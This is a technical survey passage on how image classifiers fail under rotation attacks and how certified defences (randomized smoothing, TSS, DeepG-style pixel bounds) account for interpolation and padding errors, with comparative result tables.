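On CIFAR-10, the network correctly labelled three quarters of the images when they were rotated at random, but only a quarter when an attacker chose the angle. The angles at which the ImageNet networks failed fell in separate intervals, so a network that is correct at two angles can still fail between them. Even testing every 2 degrees gives only an upper limit on accuracy over the continuous range.

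The measured accuracy also depends on the search method. An attack that followed the gradient of the network's error reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62.7 per cent, while the grid search reduced it to 2.8 per cent. The gradient attack got stuck at angles and shifts that were more harmful than nearby ones but not the most harmful overall.

To check whether the networks failed because rotation pushed content out of the frame, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas and trained new networks on them. Nothing then left the frame, but accuracy under the worst rotation was even lower, at 12.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 23.8 per cent on ImageNet. The attack can therefore succeed without any loss of content. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of orientation, because the canvas makes the picture's tilted border fully visible and the new networks had learned from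 different images.

Another experiment on CIFAR-10 compared black padding with mirror padding. The next table shows the percentage of correct labels under the grid search for networks trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

| Padding in training | Black padding in the attack | Mirror padding in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Mirror | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Both, alternating at random | 57.0 | 52.6 |

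Changing only the padding in the attack lowered the score of the network trained with black padding by 19 percentage points. Training with both padding rules prevented most of this drop. Small differences in these figures mean little, because the ordinary network scored 8.1 per cent in this experiment and 2.8 per cent in the main one under nominally the same attack.

Padding had a smaller effect when Durand and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images against turning the camera sideways. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, they could certify 34 of 100 images with black padding and 42 with either repeated-edge or mirror padding. For turns of up to 5 degrees, they could certify between 7 and 9 with each of the five padding rules they tried.

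**Interpolation.** Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation throughout, so their results do not separate the effect of blur from the effect of orientation. Some of their shifts also blurred the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, five equally spaced shifts between −3 and 3 pixels include −1.5 and 1.5, and a half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation removes the finest detail completely.

Their voting defence resamples the image again. It applies several random rotations of up to 15 degrees, with small shifts, and returns the most common label. If the attacker has already rotated the image by 30 degrees, the network may receive an image rotated by 45 degrees and interpolated twice. Voting raised accuracy under attack from 71.2 to 81.5 per cent for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, but lowered it from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent for the ordinary MNIST network.

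*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* reports results for ordinary networks under a similar attack that uses the most harmful of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent on MNIST and 26 per cent on CIFAR-10, close to the results of Engstrom and colleagues for rotation alone. On ImageNet it fell to 56 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in Engstrom and colleagues' study. The two studies used different methods to choose the angles, and may also have used different networks and image sizes, so the gap does not show that either study's network is more robust.

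Turning the camera avoids the need to pad or resample a stored image. In their 2022 study, Hu and colleagues simulated a camera in a room with one of 20 household objects on a table. They rolled the camera by up to 7 degrees either way and required the correct label at all 100 positions they tried. For a network trained on similar camera movements, accuracy fell from 93.3 to 87.5 per cent. Rotation can therefore cause errors even when the new view comes directly from the scene, although this simulation has its own sampling errors because it builds each view from separate points.

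*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) applies a fixed set of rotations to images and checks whether Gemma 3, an open-weight vision-language model from Google, still gives the same descriptions of people's identity, their demographic traits and the scene. The thesis reports that further training on rotated images fully corrected the failures and made the model "rotation-invariant". A fixed test can support that claim only for the rotated files it includes. An attacker could choose an angle between those tested, or rotate the image with software that pads and interpolates differently.

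## Certificates that account for interpolation error

A certificate must cover every angle in a range, including untested ones. For ideal rotation, there is a short proof based on random rotations, but it relies on two successive rotations being equal to one rotation by the sum of their angles. Pixel-level rotation does not follow this rule exactly. Researchers have either measured how far it departs from the rule or certified a single rotation of a known image, which does not require the rule.

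### Voting over random angles

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, changes each copy at random, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. The original method adds random noise to every pixel. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, by Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev, replaces the noise with a rotation by an angle β, drawn for each copy from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

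Suppose f gives the label A to a fraction p of the copies, with p above ½. If rotations compose, g also gives the label A after any turn of the image by less than

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. With σ = 30 degrees and p = 0.9, r is 38 degrees. The program can only estimate p from a sample, so it uses a lower limit for p, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

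To prove this, suppose an attacker turns the image x by γ. The classifier g then turns the attacked image by random angles β, and for ideal rotation

f(R_β R_γ x) = f(R_{β+γ} x).

The copies are therefore the same pictures that g would make from the clean image if it drew its angles from a bell curve centred on γ. The attack does nothing except shift the bell curve. A shift costs A the most votes when f answers A at every angle below some cutoff and at no angle above it. In that case A's share falls from p to

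Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − γ/σ),

which is above ½ as long as γ is less than r. In the example, a 20-degree attack leaves A with at least 73 per cent of the votes.

### How the proof fails on pixels

For pixel-level rotation P_θ, the equation f(P_β P_γ x) = f(P_{β+γ} x) can be false.

Suppose the 3×3 image with a single bright pixel at (1, 0) is rotated using bilinear interpolation and black padding, and f returns "dot" if any pixel exceeds 0.4 and "blank" otherwise. A single rotation by any angle leaves some pixel at 0.41 or more, so f returns "dot" for every copy of the clean image. The share p is 1, and the formula gives an unlimited radius. If an attacker first rotates the image by 45 degrees, a second rotation leaves a pixel above 0.4 only if its angle is within about 12.5 degrees of a multiple of 90 degrees. With σ = 30 degrees, only about a third of the copies meet this condition, so g returns "blank".

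Fischer and colleagues checked how often this happens with real images. They computed r for 30 images from each dataset as if rotations composed, then rotated each image by 100 random angles within its own radius. At least one rotation changed the label for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image and no MNIST images. Blackening everything outside a central disc reduced the CIFAR-10 count to 10. When they replaced the two successive rotations with one rotation by the summed angle, every violation disappeared, so the composition error was the cause.

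### Making the inner classifier ignore the error

Their repair starts by giving the composition error a name,

ε(β, γ, x) = P_β P_γ x − P_{β+γ} x,

and finding a number E that its Euclidean length does not exceed. They then replace f with a classifier h whose label stays the same under any pixel change of length up to E. The images P_β P_γ x and P_{β+γ} x differ by at most E, so

h(P_β P_γ x) = h(P_{β+γ} x).

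The pixels still do not compose, but the labels behave as if they did, and the proof for ideal rotation works again.

To build h, they use the original form of smoothing, which adds random noise to every pixel. If the noise has standard deviation s and a fraction q of the noisy copies get the same label, that label is safe against pixel changes of length up to s Φ⁻¹(q). On MNIST, with s = 0.25 and E = 0.45, at least 96.4 per cent of the noisy copies must therefore get the same label. The program has to repeat this check for every random angle. With 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies at each, it evaluates the network two million times to certify one small digit.

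A limit E that holds for every β would be hard to compute. Fischer and colleagues accept one that may fail for a fraction ρ of the random angles, usually 0.001, and compensate in the vote count. If A has a share of at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, the radius becomes

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ρ)).

For each sampled β, the method must still account for the worst angle γ that the attacker could choose. It divides the attacker's range into small pieces and bounds the worst case with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of values instead of single numbers.

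The method would not be workable without a circular mask and a blur before classification. The table lists the largest composition errors observed, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Preparation of the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Mask only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |

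The mask makes no difference on MNIST with blur because the corners of the images are already black. On photographs, the mask matters more than the blur because of cropping.

### Heuristic and distributional guarantees

The version that needs the least computation ignores ε. It gives no certificate, as the CIFAR-10 violations show, but it is a good practical defence. Against the worst of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees, it raised accuracy from 26 to 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 56 to 76 per cent on ImageNet.

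A distributional guarantee takes E from a sample of training images and estimates the share of new images for which it holds. The next table shows the percentage of test images that g labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least the given angle. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with ten classes.

| Dataset | E | Images for which E holds | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
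| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 89 | 88 | 87 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 32 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 74 | 72 | 68 | 61 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 64 | 62 | 56 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 30 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 23 | 19 | 13 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 16 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. The 2020 conference version contained a programming error, which Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, who co-wrote *TSS*, helped find.

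For the ImageNet rows, Fischer and colleagues took the worst of ten random angles because searching all of the attacker's angles was too slow for large images. They acknowledge that these certificates formally hold only against random attacks. The abstract's figure of 50 per cent on Restricted ImageNet at 30 degrees is based on these certificates.

Much of the loss in accuracy is already present on unrotated images. The CIFAR-10 network that tolerates noise, masking and blur correctly classifies only 56 per cent of ordinary test images, compared with 91 per cent for a standard network.

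A weaker distributional guarantee uses a separate E for each clean test image. This lowers the average E on CIFAR-10 to 0.34 and, with 50 random angles per image, raises the share of images certified at 30 degrees from 19 to 22 per cent. Like any clean-image certificate, it does not cover an image that is already rotated when received.

### Working back to the original image

An individual guarantee does cover the received file x′. Since P_γ x = x′, the composition error equals

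P_β x′ − P_{β+γ} x,

in which only γ and the original x are unknown. The program therefore bounds every pixel of every original that could have produced x′, and takes the largest error over that whole set. If E covers this error, and the certified radius around x′ is at least the attacker's largest angle, then g gives x and x′ the same label.

Fischer and colleagues give an example for one pixel, with pixels placed two units apart at odd coordinates and the attacker's angle between 23 and 26 degrees. The donor of the received pixel at (5, 1) must then lie in the box from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and from 2.85 to 3.11 vertically. This is close enough to the original pixel at (3, 3) for that pixel to contribute to the received pixel's value.

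Pixel (3, 3) contributes least at the far corner of the box, (4.21, 3.11), where its weight is 0.37 and the weights of its three neighbours total 0.63. The published bounds imply that the received pixel has a value of about 0.90. Even if all three neighbours were white, they would contribute only 0.63, so (3, 3) must contribute at least 0.27, which requires a value of at least 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73. Part of the box lies in the neighbouring grid square, where the same calculation gives almost the same limit.

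The program repeats this for every received pixel that could depend on (3, 3) and keeps only the values that satisfy all the limits, here 0.73 to 1. It can then repeat the calculation with these narrower ranges for the neighbours. Sometimes no value is left for some pixel, which proves that the attacker did not use an angle in the range being considered.

On MNIST, with attacks of up to 10 degrees, g labelled 82 per cent of the attacked images correctly. For 81 per cent, the program proved that the attacked image had the same label as its unseen original. Bounding the error took about a quarter of a second per image, and the voting took 25 seconds. The method fails on ImageNet because the estimated error is about 40, and it would need to be at most about 2 to be usable. A person can still easily recognize the reconstructed pictures.

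Rounding alone can require the same repair. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, studied gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power. Gamma correction moves no pixels, and two corrections compose exactly because their powers multiply. But saving the result in 8 bits introduced errors of up to 0.18 for about 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, even for modest corrections. Certified accuracy dropped significantly once they accounted for these errors, partly because the inner vote left less computing time for sampling corrections.

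### Covering the range from sampled angles

*TSS* avoids composition for rotation. It reserves smoothing over the transformation's own parameter for resolvable transformations, such as Gaussian blur, where two applications always equal one. Rotation belongs to a wider class that the paper calls differentially resolvable. For these, the step from one transformed image to another can be written as a resolvable transformation, though its parameter may depend on the image. For rotation, the step is simply addition:

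P_α x = P_{α₁} x + (P_α x − P_{α₁} x).

The method rotates the known clean image by N sampled angles and classifies each rotated image with a classifier smoothed by pixel noise. Each sample gets the correct label and a radius, and no pixel change within that radius can alter the label. Let R be the smallest of these radii. If every angle in the range gives an image within a distance M of some sample, and M is less than R, the smoothed classifier gives the correct label at every angle in the range.

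To bound M, the program places n finer samples between each pair of neighbouring angles and computes their squared distances to the two main samples. Between finer samples, it uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. If two finer samples are h apart, the squared distance at any angle between them can exceed the average of its values at those two samples by at most Lh/2. *TSS* adds Lh, which is more than enough. For rotation, L is a sum over pixels, and a pixel contributes more if it is far from the centre or if the colours along its path differ strongly.

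Computing distances takes much less compute than running a smoothed network, so the two levels of sampling save a lot of work. On CIFAR-10, with N = 556 and n = 200, the program compares about 110,000 rotated images but smooths the classifier at only 556 of them.

*TSS* certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet test images against every rotation within 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10 it certified 63.6 per cent within 30 degrees and 70.6 per cent within 10 degrees, and on MNIST it certified 97.4 per cent within 50 degrees. Unlike the ImageNet results of Fischer and colleagues, these do not depend on randomly sampling the attacker's angle.

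Under the strongest attacks in the paper, the certified ImageNet network labelled 37.8 per cent of images correctly, hardly more than the 37.0 per cent of an ordinary network that scores 74.4 per cent on unrotated images. The gain was much larger on CIFAR-10, where the certified network scored 69.4 per cent and the ordinary one 21.4 per cent for rotations within 30 degrees.

### Bounding every pixel over a range of angles

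Other verifiers give deterministic proofs without using random copies. They compute lower and upper bounds for every pixel of P_θ x over a range of angles and carry those bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score stays above the upper bound on every other class's score, no angle in the range can change the label. Because the verifier computes every P_θ x directly from the known image x, the proof doesn't require two successive rotations to equal one rotation by the sum of their angles.

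Certification is simplest with nearest-neighbour interpolation, because a range of angles gives only finitely many different images. On the 3×3 grid, the angles from 0 to 45 degrees produce three different maps, with changes at 24.3 and 30 degrees. A verifier can check every resulting image. Fischer and colleagues cite a method by Kexin Pei and colleagues that did this on ImageNet for rotations within 2 degrees, in 714 seconds per image.

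With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so verifiers compute lower and upper limits on them over a range of angles. In the nine-pixel image, the bright pixel at (1, 0) has the value cos θ (1 − sin θ) after a turn by θ between 0 and 90 degrees. From 0 to 10 degrees, this value falls from 1 to 0.814. Constant limits would have to allow every value between these two at every angle in the range. Limits that vary with the angle are much tighter. Up to rounding, the line 1 − 0.0186θ, with θ in degrees, is a lower limit, and a parallel line only 0.0025 higher is an upper limit.

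DeepPoly (2019) was the first verifier to certify rotations with bilinear interpolation. DeepG, from the same year, found much tighter lines in three steps, which Cohen and colleagues describe:

1. Sample some angles and find the line that stays below all the sampled pixel values with the smallest average gap.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the pixel's curve and the line.
3. Use it to find how far the curve could dip below the line between samples, and lower the line by that amount.

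The upper line works the same way. Cohen and colleagues' own tool, Super-DeepG (2026), replaces the slow parts. They prove that the best line in step 1 always touches at least one sample, so a program can try each sample in turn and calculate the best slope directly. Super-DeepG can also process all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor. The time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40 seconds for MNIST rotations within 30 degrees, and from about 40 minutes to 1.9 seconds for CIFAR-10 rotations within 10 degrees.

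The lines still allow images that no rotation produces, because each pixel can take any value between its two lines regardless of the other pixels. Dividing the range of angles into smaller pieces excludes more of these images. Super-DeepG certified 86 per cent of the MNIST images with pieces of 6 degrees and 98 per cent with pieces of 1 degree. The 98 per cent includes every image the network labels correctly when upright.

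A competing verifier bounds each arithmetic operation separately, which is faster but gives looser bounds. On CIFAR-10 networks trained for that verifier, it and Super-DeepG each certified about 63 per cent of images for rotations within 10 degrees. On a network without such training, Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent, while the other verifier certified at most 23 per cent, however finely it divided the range of angles.

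Durand and colleagues use several line segments per pixel and a slower verifier that can settle every case given enough time. For camera rolls of up to 5 degrees, which are exactly image rotations, they certified 61 per cent of MNIST images and 69 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, but none of the traffic signs in a driving benchmark. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, they could certify only 1 per cent of images under camera rotations of 1 degree.

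| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Larger images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, distributional | 85% (±30°) | 25% (±30°) | ImageNet: 6% (±30°, random attacks only) |
| *TSS* | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | ImageNet: 30.4% (±30°) |
| Cohen and colleagues | 98% (±30°) | 65% (±10°) | TinyImageNet: 18% (±5°) |
| Durand and colleagues | 61% (0° to 5°) | 69% (0° to 5°) | Runway images: 1% (1°) |

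The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks, angles and preprocessing differ. Even the circular mask, which smoothing depends on, can make a pixel-bounding verifier certify fewer images. When Fischer and colleagues added the mask to DeepG, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified fell from 65 to 32 per cent.

Pixel bounds also work for moving objects. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) verifies neural networks that control a machine from camera images. It applies DeepG's bounds to each object in the scene, such as the two links of a swinging arm, and then combines the objects into one picture. The model draws every frame by rotating a stored picture of each link to its current angle. Since the machine's state keeps track of that angle, the pixels are never rotated a second time, and interpolation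 errors do not build up over time.

### When the attacker uses different software

All the main results above assume bilinear interpolation. The proofs differ in what happens if the attacker's program, Q, uses another method.

| Method | Values outside the frame | Condition for covering Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Black, with a circular mask | E must also bound P_β Q_γ x − P_{β+γ} x |
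| *TSS* | Irrelevant, because of the mask | Q_α x must lie within R − M of P_α x |
| Cohen and colleagues | Fade to black | The pixel bounds must contain Q_θ x |
| Durand and colleagues | Black in the main tests | The pixel bounds must contain Q_θ x |

The mask in *TSS* removes the padding problem completely for a single rotation, because rotation maps the disc onto itself.

Fischer and colleagues' method needs a new estimate of E whenever the interpolation changes, and the new value may be too large to use. On CIFAR-10, E = 0.55 covers 99 per cent of images if both rotations use bilinear interpolation, but only 27 per cent if both use bicubic. Bicubic interpolation needs E = 1.10 to cover 99 per cent, which is more than the inner classifier can tolerate. The change hardly matters on MNIST, where they certified 90 of 100 images at 30 degrees with bicubic interpolation and 91 with bilinear.

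A *TSS* certificate can also cover some rotations computed by other software, because any image within R − M of a covered rotation keeps its label. The paper also certifies rotation combined with a brightness change and an extra pixel change of length 0.05, to allow for an attacker who does not rotate the image precisely. That allowance is smaller than the typical error from rounding to 8 bits, which is about 0.054 inside the mask for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.39 for a 224×224 photograph. *TSS* defines rotation without a rounding step, so a certificate for saved 8-bit files would have to include this error in M.

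As printed, Cohen and colleagues' definition numbers the pixels from 1 to n but rotates the image about n/2, which is half a pixel from the true centre, (n+1)/2. A proof for rotation about one centre does not automatically hold for the other.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that needs no rotation formula. Transformation-specific certificates cover only transformations chosen in advance. The new method instead takes the 500 images in a dataset that are closest to x, measures how they vary, and shapes the pixel noise to match. The certified region is an ellipsoid that stretches furthest in the directions in which these images differ most. In a test on detecting smiles in photographs of faces, the method certified 92 per cent of images at a noise level where ordinary smoothing certified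 45 per cent, although the two percentages refer to regions of different shapes.

The proof does not assume anything about interpolation or padding, but it also does not certify any range of angles. Variation among 500 images spans at most 499 dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixels in a photograph, and the ellipsoid has no thickness in the remaining directions, so even a slightly rotated copy of x will generally lie outside it. The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed from x. The proof does not cover a deployed system that receives a rotated file and computes the shape from that file's neighbours instead.
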